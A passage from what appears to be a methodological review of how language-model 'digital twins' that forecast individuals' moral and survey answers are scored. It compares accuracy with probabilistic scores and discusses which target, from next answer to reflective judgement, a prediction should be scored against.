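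Park and colleagues found less of this when the model had better information. The standard deviation of the model's answers was 70% of the participants' when it was given demographics, and 87% when it was given interviews and surveys. With demographics, the model agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

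However, predictions should vary somewhat less than recorded answers, which include each person's unpredictable day-to-day variation. If a question has a reliability of 0.67, perfect forecasts of everyone's average answer would have a standard deviation 82% (√0.67) as large as that of the recorded answers. A spread of 87% could therefore be about right for predictions, although it would be too small for a simulation meant to reproduce the population.

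Scoring by exact matches can favour predicting the same answer for everyone. Suppose each person has their own probability, between 55% and 95%, of calling a kind lie wrong. The most accurate prediction is then "wrong" for every person. A model with each person's exact probability would make the same predictions as a model with only the majority view, so both would have the same accuracy.

### Moral and social values

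In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues turned the answers of about 93,000 people in the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". To test whether models could predict a person's values, they gave the models up to 200 statements from each of 800 of these people and had the models choose the statement that matched the person's answer to each of 39 other questions. Models of the time were right 55% to 65% of the time when the statements they chose from showed only which side a person was on.

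| Method | Choosing a side | Choosing the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o without information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |

The 200 statements raised GPT-4o's score on the first task by almost nine percentage points, but it still did slightly worse than always giving the world's most common answer. The last method found the people who had given the most similar answers and used their answers as votes. Its success shows that the statements contained useful information about the person that GPT-4o didn't use. A small language model trained on other people's answers did about as well as the vote.

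Questions about ethical values and norms were among the easiest. GPT-4o predicted answers correctly about 78% of the time with the statements and 66% without them. These figures can't be normalised, because each person answered only once. They are also two years old, so they are mainly useful as a record of the field's early results.

Dickerson and colleagues tested what language models learn from examples of a person's moral choices. They used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between kidney patients. They showed eight models 20 of each person's choices and had them predict the other 20. The models were right 51% to 64% of the time, compared with 54% to 64% without examples. The examples made some models more accurate, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 58% to 64%, and made others less accurate.

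A decision tree trained on the same 20 choices reached 77%, and a small neural network reached 82%. So 20 choices are enough to learn much about how someone allocates kidneys, and the language models weren't learning it from their prompts. The newest of these language models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. But the comparison takes very little computation, and without it, 64% could have been mistaken for the limit of how well anyone can predict such choices.

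### Misses that accuracy cannot explain

Even with a retest, it can be hard to tell how many misses come from the model's errors and how many from variation in people's answers. Park and colleagues' simulations missed 27.2% of answers when given both interviews and surveys. If the best possible accuracy is between 79.5% and 89%, as the previous section calculated from the retest, variation accounts for 11 to 20.5 of those percentage points and the model's errors for the other 7 to 16. So the model may be close to the best possible accuracy, or its errors may cause more of the misses than variation does.

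Comparisons between groups have the same uncertainty. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy of these simulations differed by 5.2 percentage points between the political groups they predicted best and worst. When people were retested, their own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent groups, so the model may have been equally good at predicting all of them. Without the retest, the gap in accuracy would have looked like bias in the model. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. If these people also answer more consistently, that could explain some of the gap.

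Accuracy also gives a correct prediction the same credit whatever probability the model assigned to it. For example, a model might predict 100 yes-or-no answers, assigning 99% probability to 60 of its predictions and 50% to the other 40. If these probabilities are correct, we can expect 59.4 + 20 = 79.4 of the predictions to be right. A second model that correctly assigns 79.4% to every prediction has the same expected accuracy.

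Suppose a researcher can ask the person only 40 of the questions. With the first model, the researcher asks the 40 doubtful ones and can expect less than one mistake among the other 60. The second model gives no guidance about which questions to ask, so the researcher can expect about 12 mistakes among the remaining 60. The models are equally accurate, but the first is far more useful to anyone who can check some of its answers.

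### When accuracy is good enough

Accuracy is popular because it is practical. It is easy to understand that a model matched 73 answers out of 100, while a correlation of 0.20 or a Brier score of 0.42 needs explaining. Accuracy also requires only one answer per question from the model, so researchers can use it to compare language models with decision trees, human guessers, or the person's own retest.

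Some uses need only one answer. A tool that allocates a kidney on a doctor's behalf has to pick a patient, whether the doctor would choose that patient 70% or 95% of the time. If every wrong pick is equally bad, the share of picks that match the doctor's is the right measure. Accuracy can also reveal errors that a correlation misses. A twin that rates every act two points too harshly can have a perfect correlation with the person's ratings but an exact-match accuracy of zero.

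Accuracy is less informative when most people give similar answers. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) used twins to predict ratings of messages on a five-point scale, where people mostly chose the two most positive ratings. A model can then be quite accurate without identifying who disliked a message. The researchers therefore added a score that gives each of the five ratings equal weight, and another that checks only whether the prediction is in the right direction. For moral questions, the equal-weight score would reveal a model that always predicts the majority view.

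Accuracy counts every mistake the same, though mistakes are rarely all equally bad, even for a tool that must choose. A doctor torn between two patients might accept either choice, but would probably object if the tool picked a patient they would never have chosen.

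## Language models scored on the probabilities they give

If a model gives a probability for every possible answer, researchers can score it with the log score, the Brier score or the ranked probability score (RPS). With all three, a model gets its best average score when its probabilities are right. Only a few studies have scored forecasts of individuals this way. Their results depend heavily on what they compare the model with, because a forecast that ignores the individual is often hard to beat.

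### How much a description of a person is worth

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested which kinds of information about a person help a language model predict their answers. They gave the model either nothing, demographic facts, examples of the person's earlier answers, or a value profile, a written description of the person's values. A second language model wrote each profile from the same example answers. For each kind of information, the researchers trained a separate copy of the first model on half of the people and scored its probabilities on the other half.

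They measure information as a fall in the log score:

information = average log score without it − average log score with it.

Suppose each person in half of a population says that a kind lie is wrong with probability 0.7, and each person in the other half says so with probability 0.3. A model with no information about a person should forecast 0.5, which gives an average log score of 0.69. If example answers reveal which half the person belongs to, the score falls by 0.08, to 0.61. If a written profile lowers the score to 0.63, the profile keeps (0.69 − 0.63) / (0.69 − 0.61) = 75% of the information in the examples.

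On four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the examples. Demographic facts added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

The 70% is a share of the information this model could use from the examples, which may be much less than there is to know about a person. On two of the datasets, the model also seems to have learned more about types of people than about individuals. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile, the forecasts were about as good as with a separate profile for each person.

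One of the four datasets, ValuePrism, contains moral judgements of about 31,000 actions, such as choosing not to get a vaccine. The model put 92% on "moral" for this action when given a profile that stressed individual liberty, and 94% on "immoral" when given one that put the collective good first. However, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a separate rater, so the raters are not people. The result shows that a model can learn how a single value applies to new cases, but it is weak evidence about predicting a person, who has to weigh many values against one another.

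Sorensen and colleagues treat each person as having one "correct" answer to each question, and note in a footnote that this holds only as far as people are self-consistent. The assumption does not affect their comparisons between kinds of information, because a person's own variation adds the same amount to the log score with and without the information, and so cancels out. But it does affect estimates of how much a model still has to learn. If everyone had a single fixed answer, a perfect forecaster would have a log score of 0, whereas in the example even a perfect forecaster cannot get below 0.61.

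The researchers also checked calibration and describe the forecasts as very well calibrated. They trained the model on each example only once, which helps preserve calibration. But the check compares probabilities with frequencies across people, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities are right for any one person.

### Forecasts from demographics alone

Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared language models with a simple lookup table in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). For each person, the table gives the answers of real people with the same demographics, or of a broader group when too few match. The researchers built the table from half of the respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and tested it on people from the other half.

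Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were given the same demographic facts and asked for either a single answer or a probability for each option. On ten General Social Survey questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model came within 0.1 percentage points of it, and the smaller Llama was up to 9 points behind. On 16 questions about values from the World Values Survey, all four models were 11 to 22 points behind the table.

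The stated probabilities on the World Values Survey give a more detailed picture. Each cell shows the model's result followed by the lookup table's result on the same answers:

| Model | Accuracy of the most probable answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% / 40.4% | 1.76 / 1.70 | 0.80 / 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% / 38.8% | 1.88 / 1.85 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
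| Llama 70B | 26.7% / 38.8% | 1.94 / 1.85 | 0.82 / 0.74 |

The smaller Llama's results are hardly usable because 85% of its replies on this survey were invalid. Haiku also gave more invalid replies than usual, which is why the lookup table has a different score beside Haiku's. Sonnet did better than Haiku when each was compared with the lookup table on the same answers. Haiku has a better log score than Sonnet, but it was scored on an easier set of answers.

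All three models score worse than the table on every measure, but by very different amounts. Sonnet's log score is worse by only 0.03: it typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 15.3%, while the table gave it 15.7% (e^−1.88 and e^−1.85). Yet Sonnet's most probable answer was right 11 percentage points less often than the table's. This may be because many people choose the same point on a long scale, such as one of the ends, while Sonnet spreads its probability over several points. Sonnet would then be much less accurate when people give the popular answer, but its log score would partly recover when they give a rare one.

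On the General Social Survey, the two Claude models had a log score of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the table, and a Brier score of 0.52, compared with 0.50. The smaller Llama's log score was 1.03. None of the models beat the table, and in that sense Chen and colleagues are right to conclude that a larger model doesn't solve the problem. But on this survey the larger models came much closer to the table than the smallest one did.

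The study also reports an earth mover's distance for each forecast, and the models do worse on this measure too. But the distance is measured from a single recorded answer, which favours overconfidence, as explained earlier. This result therefore adds little to the evidence from the log and Brier scores.

Part of the problem may be that the models exaggerate how much demographics reveal about a person's views. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A model that makes this mistake will be too confident about anyone who disagrees with most people in their group.

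These results apply only to models given a person's demographics and nothing else. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and earlier survey answers helped much more than demographics did.

### Models built to give probabilities

In autumn 2026, several companies began to offer "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 of these models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The 68 questions were about performance at work, engagement and attitudes to change, so the results may not apply to moral questions. The researchers gave each model eleven facts about a person, including their age, education, position and the intensity of recent changes at their workplace.

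The researchers used the RPS to score the forecasts for 100 of the employees. As a benchmark, they gave everyone the same forecast, which was how often the other 163 employees had chosen each answer. They also fitted a regression that predicted each answer from the same eleven facts.

| Forecast | RPS compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Regression on the eleven facts | 1.0% better |
| The 14 decision models | 6% to 55% worse (median 20%) |
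| Each decision model's average forecast, given to everyone | 7% to 51% worse |
| Equal probability for every answer | 42% worse |
| Each decision model's expected answer, rounded and treated as certain | 48% to 105% worse |

All 14 models scored worse than the benchmark, and two scored worse than giving every answer the same probability. The log score led to the same conclusion, with losses of 7% to 62%.

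In the third row, everyone is given the model's average forecast, which should help if the model's forecasts are poor because it misjudges individuals. This made little difference for most models, so they were mainly wrong about how often employees in general choose each answer. A small survey of other people can correct that kind of error.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore tested whether the forecasts contained useful information about individuals that poor calibration was hiding. They mixed each forecast with the benchmark:

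new forecast = *w* × model's forecast + (1 − *w*) × other people's answer frequencies.

For example, if a model gives an answer a 95% chance and 60% of other people chose it, a weight of 0.1 on the model's forecast gives a combined forecast of 63.5%. The researchers chose the weight that worked best for 99 of the people, applied it to the remaining person, and repeated this for everyone. The best weights were 0.05 to 0.25. The combined forecasts scored between 0.5% worse and 0.9% better than the benchmark, and none was clearly better.

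The models' predictions captured some of the differences between individuals. The correlation between their expected answers and people's real answers averaged 0.10 to 0.19 across questions, compared with 0.15 for the regression. But their predictions varied more from person to person than the eleven facts justified. Mixing reduces this variation but keeps some of the model's error about the average employee. Correcting the average first, then shrinking the differences between people, might have worked slightly better.

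The regression's gain of 1.0% suggests that these facts were of little use for predicting the employees' answers. Their earlier answers or an interview might have been far more informative, so the employees weren't necessarily unpredictable. Without a retest, we can't tell how much of the benchmark's error came from employees whose answers would vary from day to day.

These models gave poor probabilities, but replacing the probabilities with a single answer made the forecasts much worse, as the last row of the table shows. Studies that collect only one answer from a model risk the same problem.

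### Three ways to get probabilities from a language model

An ordinary language model writes text, so researchers need some way to turn its output into probabilities. They have three main options:

- They can read the model's token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model calculates a probability for each possible next token before it picks one.
- They can ask the model to state a probability for every answer.
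- They can ask for one answer many times and count the replies.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight variants of existing methods, including some that produce only one answer. They used ten openly available models to generate 32 million answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany.

Token probabilities can be hard to use in practice. To find the chance that a simulated voter chooses Donald Trump, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin that answer, such as "Don" and "Tru". If the model is likely to start with "My answer is" instead, the researcher can learn little about the choice from the first token. Some companies also disclose probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

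The results also depended on how the options were presented. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options or labelled them with letters, and checked whether the model's most probable answer stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated probabilities, and 0.74 when they had to choose a single valid option.

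Stated probabilities consistently best matched the answers of groups, such as women or people from one state. Chen and colleagues found the same in the General Social Survey. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' and people's overall answers was 0.011 to 0.023 with stated probabilities and 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers. For individuals, Ahnert and colleagues scored only the most probable answer, so their study doesn't show which method gives the best probabilities for one person.

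A stated probability is a prediction about the person, whereas token probabilities and repeated samples describe what the model tends to output. The prediction can be more or less spread out than the model's own replies. If the answer is a single token and the model writes no reasoning first, repeated sampling at the standard setting just estimates the token probabilities. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine cognition, distinguishes predictions about people from the model's own replies and uses stated probabilities for that reason. When its researchers also sampled ten replies per question from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the replies were further from people's answers than the stated probabilities were in the vast majority of experiments.

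### Why repeated replies do not measure a person's variation

Sampling a digital twin's reply 20 times may look like the equivalent of asking a person on 20 days. But the replies vary because the software picks tokens at random, and the researcher can make them vary more or less by changing a setting called the temperature. If a twin says "wrong" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, its probability at a temperature of *T* is

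0.7^(1/*T*) / (0.7^(1/*T*) + 0.3^(1/*T*)).

The twin says "wrong" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 60% of the time at a temperature of 2. Near 0, it says "wrong" every time. The person's own answers vary for reasons unrelated to this setting, such as which considerations come to mind that day.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested repeated replies as forecasts, using data from *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), their earlier audit of 37 text-writing models on the same Lithuanian survey. In that audit, a simulated employee's answers varied less across the survey than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points rather than 1.19. For 30 of the employees, the researchers had also sampled 20 complete sets of answers from each of 31 models.

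These repeated replies, used as forecasts, had an RPS 41% to 104% worse than that of other people's answer frequencies, with a median of 57%. Having only 20 replies explains a small part of this gap. When the researchers drew 20 answers from each decision model's probabilities and scored them the same way, the scores were typically 5 percentage points worse.

The main reason is that the replies were too alike. The researchers measured their spread with entropy, the expected log score of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The median entropy of the repeated replies was 0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), about the same as giving one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. The entropy of other people's answers was 1.36 nats, equivalent to almost four equally likely answers. For all 31 models, pooling a model's replies for all the employees gave a better forecast of each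 employee than using only its replies for that employee.

This shows that repeated replies are overconfident forecasts. It doesn't show that real employees vary more than their twins, because the 1.36 nats include lasting differences between people. A simulation of someone's day-to-day behaviour should include only that person's own variation, while a forecast also has to allow for what the forecaster doesn't know about them.

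*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) comes closer to testing the second kind of spread. It used an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to answer 14 survey questions repeatedly as each of 200 simulated people. It compared the results with the Rasch model, a standard model in psychological testing in which each answer is partly random even when the person's underlying level is stable. The simulated people's estimated levels varied between runs, but the variance was only 34% to 38% of what the Rasch model implies. The temperature was 1, so the researchers had not deliberately reduced the variation. However, the Rasch model's figure is theoretical, and only a retest of real people could show how much they vary.

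A researcher could raise the temperature until a twin's answers varied as much as a typical person's. The twin still wouldn't match its own person unless its answers varied on the questions that person finds hard. For example, two people might both change 15% of their answers on a retest, one mostly about lying and the other mostly about kidney patients. A single temperature setting can't make their twins differ in this way if the underlying probabilities don't.

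### Forecasts that improve as the person answers

The models described so far get all their information about a person at the start. Wang and colleagues' system, which chooses questions to reduce uncertainty, instead updates its forecast after each answer. It starts with 2,058 personas based on the participants in the Twin-2K-500 dataset. For each persona, GPT-5-mini gives the probability of every answer to 91 four-option questions from the World Values Survey. The system then treats a new person as one of these personas, though which one is unknown.

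After each answer, it updates the weight of every persona with Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the persona would give this answer.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the weights must be rescaled to add up to 1. The forecast for any other question is the weighted average of the personas' probabilities.

Suppose there are only two personas, with equal weights. The first has a 90% chance of saying that breaking a promise is wrong and an 80% chance of saying that a kind lie is wrong. The second has chances of 30% and 40%. Before the person answers any questions, the forecast for the kind lie is 60%. If the person says that breaking a promise is wrong, the first persona's weight rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and the forecast for the kind lie becomes 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

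Wang and colleagues tested the system on 17,692 people by predicting their answers to five randomly chosen questions. Before the test, they used the answers of about 70,000 other people to learn how common each persona is. They compared choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers with asking everyone the same list of questions. They also compared the system with the best of four conventional adaptive tests, all trained on the same 70,000 people's answers.

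| Questions asked | Log score, chosen for each person | Log score, same list for everyone | Log score, best conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.044 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.033 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.015 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1.011 |
| 86 (all) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

Giving each of the four options a 25% chance would score 1.386. Personalised questions worked best at first, but the fixed list overtook them. With the fixed list, the model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 35% after five questions and 38% after 20, its best result. The forecasts were therefore informative, but most of the uncertainty remained.

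Asking more than 20 questions from the fixed list made the forecasts worse. If the personas were an accurate model of real people, extra questions would not make forecasts worse on average. Wang and colleagues explain that with personalised questions, the system can settle on the wrong persona early and then refine that mistake, while a fixed list covers a wider range of topics. The system also assumes that a person's answers are independent once their persona is known. If several questions measure much the same attitude, the system counts the same evidence more than once and its forecasts become too confident.

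Another experiment shows the value of stated probabilities. The researchers replaced them with a probability of 90% for each persona's most likely answer and about 3.3% for each of the other three options. With the fixed list, the log score rose to 1.29 after 20 questions and 1.47 after all 86. The second score is worse than giving the four options equal probabilities. The scores rose because each answer counted for too much. One unexpected answer cuts a persona's weight by a factor of 27 compared with a persona that predicted it, and two cut it by a factor of 729. If a person wavers on a few questions, the persona that suits them best could easily lose almost all its weight.

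Making the original probabilities sharper or flatter usually made the forecasts worse too, although sharpening helped slightly with small numbers of fixed questions. So the probabilities seem to have about the right spread for this task. But they don't measure how much one person's answers vary, because each person in the World Values Survey answered each question only once.

### The missing test on repeated moral answers

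No published study appears to have scored a model's probabilities against many repeated answers from the same person to the same moral question. Several studies have some of what such a test would need.

Keswani and colleagues have the most suitable data, with 6 to 10 answers from each person to each repeated kidney comparison, but they scored their models only by error rate. Boerstler and colleagues had fewer participants but more repetitions, and some people in their second study saw the same comparison up to 20 times. They did not test forecasts of how often a person would choose each patient. Dickerson and colleagues tested language models on individuals' choices, but they measured only the models' accuracy, and each person's 40 comparisons were all different.

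The survey in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) includes moral dilemmas and has five pairs of questions that present the same trade-off in two different forms. People took the same position on both questions in only 33% of pairs. The researchers also checked whether a model predicted each person's inconsistency, which few studies attempt. But the two questions in a pair are worded differently, and choosing an option that has no counterpart in the other question automatically counts as inconsistent. The 33% therefore doesn't measure how often people would repeat their answer to an identical question.

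Researchers could run a first version of the missing test on the existing kidney data. To measure how difficult each person found the repeated comparisons, Keswani and colleagues estimated the person's priorities from their other choices. The Bradley–Terry model converts these priorities into a probability that the person chooses A in each repeated comparison. Researchers could compare this probability with the share of times the person chose A, and do the same for a language model shown the same other choices. If someone who chooses A 70% of the time gives 20 answers, even a perfect forecast would have an average squared error of 0.42 / 20 = 0.021, by the formula in the section on distances. This is small enough for researchers to detect forecasts that are wrong by 20 or 30 percentage points, particularly when they average over many people.

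Such a test could also show whether a 70% forecast is right for each person or only on average across the group, which a calibration check on single answers cannot.

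## Which answer a prediction should be scored against

Scoring a model against repeated answers makes sense if the aim is to predict how often a person gives each answer. A hospital that wants a tool to act on a doctor's values, or a family deciding how to treat an unconscious relative, may have a different aim. When someone wavers, a model can be right about their next answer, the distribution of their answers, a stable attitude or their reflective judgement, and wrong about the others. Whoever scores the model has to choose which of these to score, and can't make that choice using statistics alone.

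### The next answer

The person's next answer is the only one of the four targets that a researcher can observe directly. The researcher can score a prediction against it without deciding whether the person was careless, torn or tired. This suits a digital twin that replaces part of a survey, since the survey would have recorded people's slips too.

An ethical argument also supports this target. The philosopher Ben Schwan separates two concerns behind respect for a patient's autonomy. Authenticity means that a choice fits the person's commitments, and sovereignty means that the person controls what is theirs to control. Officials must count a vote even if the voter chose on a whim. If sovereignty is what matters, the answer a person actually gives has authority, even if they would have answered differently the next day. But a forecast gives the person no control, so this argument supports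 asking people more than it supports predicting their answers.

The main objection is that a model can score better by predicting slips and order effects. For example, a doctor choosing which patient gets a kidney might tend to pick the one on the left of the screen when tired. A model that learns this habit will score better, and a tool built on the model would give some kidneys to patients because of where their details appeared. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling the positions and hiding them from the model, but only for influences they know about.

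The researcher needs only one new answer per question from the person, given after the forecast and in the setting where the forecast will be used. The Brier score is suitable, or the log score if the model must never assign zero probability to an answer that people sometimes give.

### The answer distribution

If a doctor chooses patient A on seven days out of ten, a 70% forecast for patient A is exactly right, and the scorer doesn't have to treat the other three answers as mistakes. This is an advantage when both answers express something the doctor cares about.

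However, the distribution of answers doesn't separate doubt from fatigue. Suppose one doctor is torn and chooses patient A 80% of the time, whether rested or tired. Another chooses A 90% of the time when rested and 50% when tired, and is tired for a quarter of the choices. The second doctor also chooses A 80% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5), so both get the same forecast. But the second would presumably want a tool to imitate the answers they gave when rested.

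A researcher could record how tired people are and predict only the answers they give when rested. But then someone has to decide which conditions disqualify an answer. Grief is harder to justify excluding than exhaustion, because it can distort a person's judgement or make them notice what matters to them.

The other objection is that estimating one person's probabilities takes too many repeated answers. Estimating a share of 70% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84 independent answers, and nobody could give 84 answers about the same kind lie without remembering some of them. This is a serious problem for describing one person on one question, but a smaller one for comparing models. As an earlier section showed, two answers per question from many people are enough to separate a model's average squared error from the people's own variation. Squared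 distance is the natural score because, on average, it is smallest when the prediction matches the true probabilities, however few answers there are.

### A stable attitude

A hospital might use an allocation tool for years, so it has reason to care more about a doctor's lasting attitude than the doctor's mood on one afternoon. To estimate that attitude, a researcher would ask several questions about the same issue, in different formats and in at least three survey waves. The researcher can then score the model's forecast by taking its squared distance from the average of answers withheld from the model and subtracting the error that remains in that average. If the attitude is a yes or no, the researcher could also use accuracy corrected for departures from the doctor's usual answer.

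All of this assumes that the person's answers reflect an existing attitude. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while they are answering. He opens with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire's view best describes preferences.

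The evidence comes mainly from gambles. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when people had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet asked more for the second. Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes and changing the procedure. They finally succeeded in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency.

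Repeating the question would not solve this problem. Someone could choose the first bet every time and still put a higher price on the second bet every time, so each method would give a stable answer but the two answers would conflict. Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to information that matches the form of the answer, so the size of the prize matters more when they have to name a sum of money. When the prizes were things like dinners or cinema passes, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. In a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people know what they want or sometimes have to construct their preferences from whatever cues are available.

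One reply is that "constructed" has two meanings. *Values and preferences* distinguishes a preference that changes with the context from one that a person calculates while deciding. A calculated answer can still be stable. For example, most people work out 17 × 24 afresh each time but get the same result if they make no mistakes.

There is also evidence that people have stable underlying preferences. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision but returned to their earlier level within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. Simon et al. conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, but the return to an earlier level is also what we would expect if people had stable attitudes.

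Economists have a parallel dispute about "preference purification", the attempt to recover what people would have preferred without their errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Sugden's *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* describes the underlying assumption that this agent has some way of reasoning that yields the same preferences in every context. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent if we define rationality by its structure, which philosophers usually take to mean that a person's attitudes fit together. This definition avoids the psychological assumption, but it doesn't identify which attitude should change, since the gambler could become consistent by changing either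 the choice or the price.

A researcher can partly test whether moral answers reflect a stable attitude by asking in more than one format. If people's ratings of a kind lie and their choices between a kind liar and an honest friend agree once averaged, a stable attitude is a reasonable target for prediction. If the two formats keep disagreeing, it is safer to predict each format separately.

### The judgement reached on reflection

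When people talk about someone's values, they often mean what the person would stand by after thinking it over. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls based his account of moral reasoning on "considered judgements". He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. By that standard, the wavering answers about the kind lie may not be considered judgements. The person would reason from moral views they are sure of to a verdict on the lie. A model given those firm views might therefore predict the verdict better than one given only the ten wavering answers.

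In the philosopher Peter Railton's version of ideal-advisor theory, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories that rely on people's actual preferences from those that rely on informed or ideal ones. Informed preferences are easier to study than other idealised preferences because researchers can give people information and ask again, but can't make them perfectly rational.

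Researchers rarely observe reflection, and its result may depend on how they prompt it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, for example, each chatbot moved people towards the position it argued for. Someone who had reflected with the other chatbot might have reached a different conclusion, which would count equally as their reflective judgement.

A defender can reply that some prompts are better than others. A fair procedure would present the strongest reasons on both sides in random order, show people where their own answers conflict, and give them time before asking again. Researchers could then test how much the procedure affects people's answers by randomly assigning them to two versions of it. If 80% call the kind lie wrong after one version and 60% after the other, at least a fifth of people would have answered differently under the other version. The rest may well have a single reflective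 judgement that a model can predict correctly.

The Brier score also works here, with the answer after reflection as the outcome. The forecaster should see only what the person said before reflecting, and the researcher should report the procedure along with the score.

### The earlier preference, the later one or neither

Keswani and colleagues want AI to follow legitimate changes of view and ignore arbitrary ones. That rule can favour the earlier preference, the later one or neither when applied to the participants in their kidney study.

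Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. If they did so because they were tired, their earlier choices are a better guide, since they made those when they were still weighing all the information. If making choices had taught them what they cared about, their later choices are better. Others kept using many characteristics and contradicting themselves. Perhaps their preferences had not formed yet, in which case neither their earlier nor their later choices are a good guide, and the researchers suggest showing them more cases before fitting a model. Or perhaps they wanted to deliberate about each case separately. Then the system could follow their current preferences while pointing out where their answers conflict.

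Some training methods give more weight to a person's latest choices, which helps if the person has changed their mind but does harm if their answers vary at random. Others treat inconsistent choices as noise, which suits random variation but also discounts the first signs of a real change of mind.

Choices alone rarely show why participants' answers changed, but a break might help. If participants rest for a few weeks and then make only a handful of choices, a change caused by fatigue should disappear, while one caused by learning should mostly remain. A lasting change can also be a bias they acquired, and asking whether they endorse the change would help to distinguish bias from learning.

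### What an incapacitated patient would want

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose as the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgement. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies that put the same hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time, and those the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies relevant to dementia, reports median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

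These figures look worse when compared with simple benchmarks. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the individual and predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where they could test it, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time.

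Patients' own wishes also vary. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that in 17 of 24 studies, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

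The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable after a single change at any time. Suppose a patient has a constant 90% chance of giving their usual answer. The chance that their answers will not all match is 18% with two assessments and 52% with seven, which is the most assessments in any of the studies. The chance rises by about seven percentage points per added assessment, which is also what Murali and colleagues found when they compared the better studies. The time between assessments and the length of the study had no significant effect. So part of the reported instability could come from patients whose chance of giving each answer stayed the same.

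Some of the variation is probably real change, though. Patients' wishes shifted with their health, their emotional state and their understanding of their prognosis. In one study, patients who misjudged their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A change that follows a better understanding of the illness looks legitimate in Keswani and colleagues' sense, but one that follows depression is harder to classify.

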